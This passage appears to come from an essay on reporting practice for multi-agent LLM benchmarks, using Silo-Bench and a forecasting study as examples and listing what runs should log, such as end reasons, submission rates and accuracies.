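Zhang and colleagues have released Silo-Bench's code, which should show whether the program treats a null as a distinct answer, how much partial credit a null gets, and how it handles a crashed run. The code can't show how often nulls and crashes occurred, so the researchers would also have to count them in their saved logs.

Reporting missing results properly takes little space. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares five ways of organising agents that make forecasts about 100 markets. Six of the 500 forecasts failed because of network errors or malformed responses, and the harness replaced them with a forecast of 50%. The main results leave these six out, and a second analysis includes them as if they were real forecasts. The published data also give the number of failures in each setup, which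 was at most two. Readers can therefore check that the failures hardly matter.

A multi-agent benchmark should log and report at least the following:

- **Why each run ended.** The log should record whether all agents submitted, the run reached a limit or something crashed. It should also record when each agent submitted, or the likely reason if it didn't. The report should include the number of excluded runs.
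- **The submission rate.** Readers need it for every configuration, because an overall average could hide one model or team size with many missing answers.
- **Both accuracies.** Publishing the number of correct, wrong and missing answers lets readers calculate both the success rate and the accuracy among submitters. Unanimous success should appear next to them.
- **Scores at several round budgets.** For Silo-Bench, the researchers could calculate these from their existing logs.
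- **Repeated runs on a subset.** For Silo-Bench, running a random tenth of the combinations of task and configuration two more times would take 324 extra runs.
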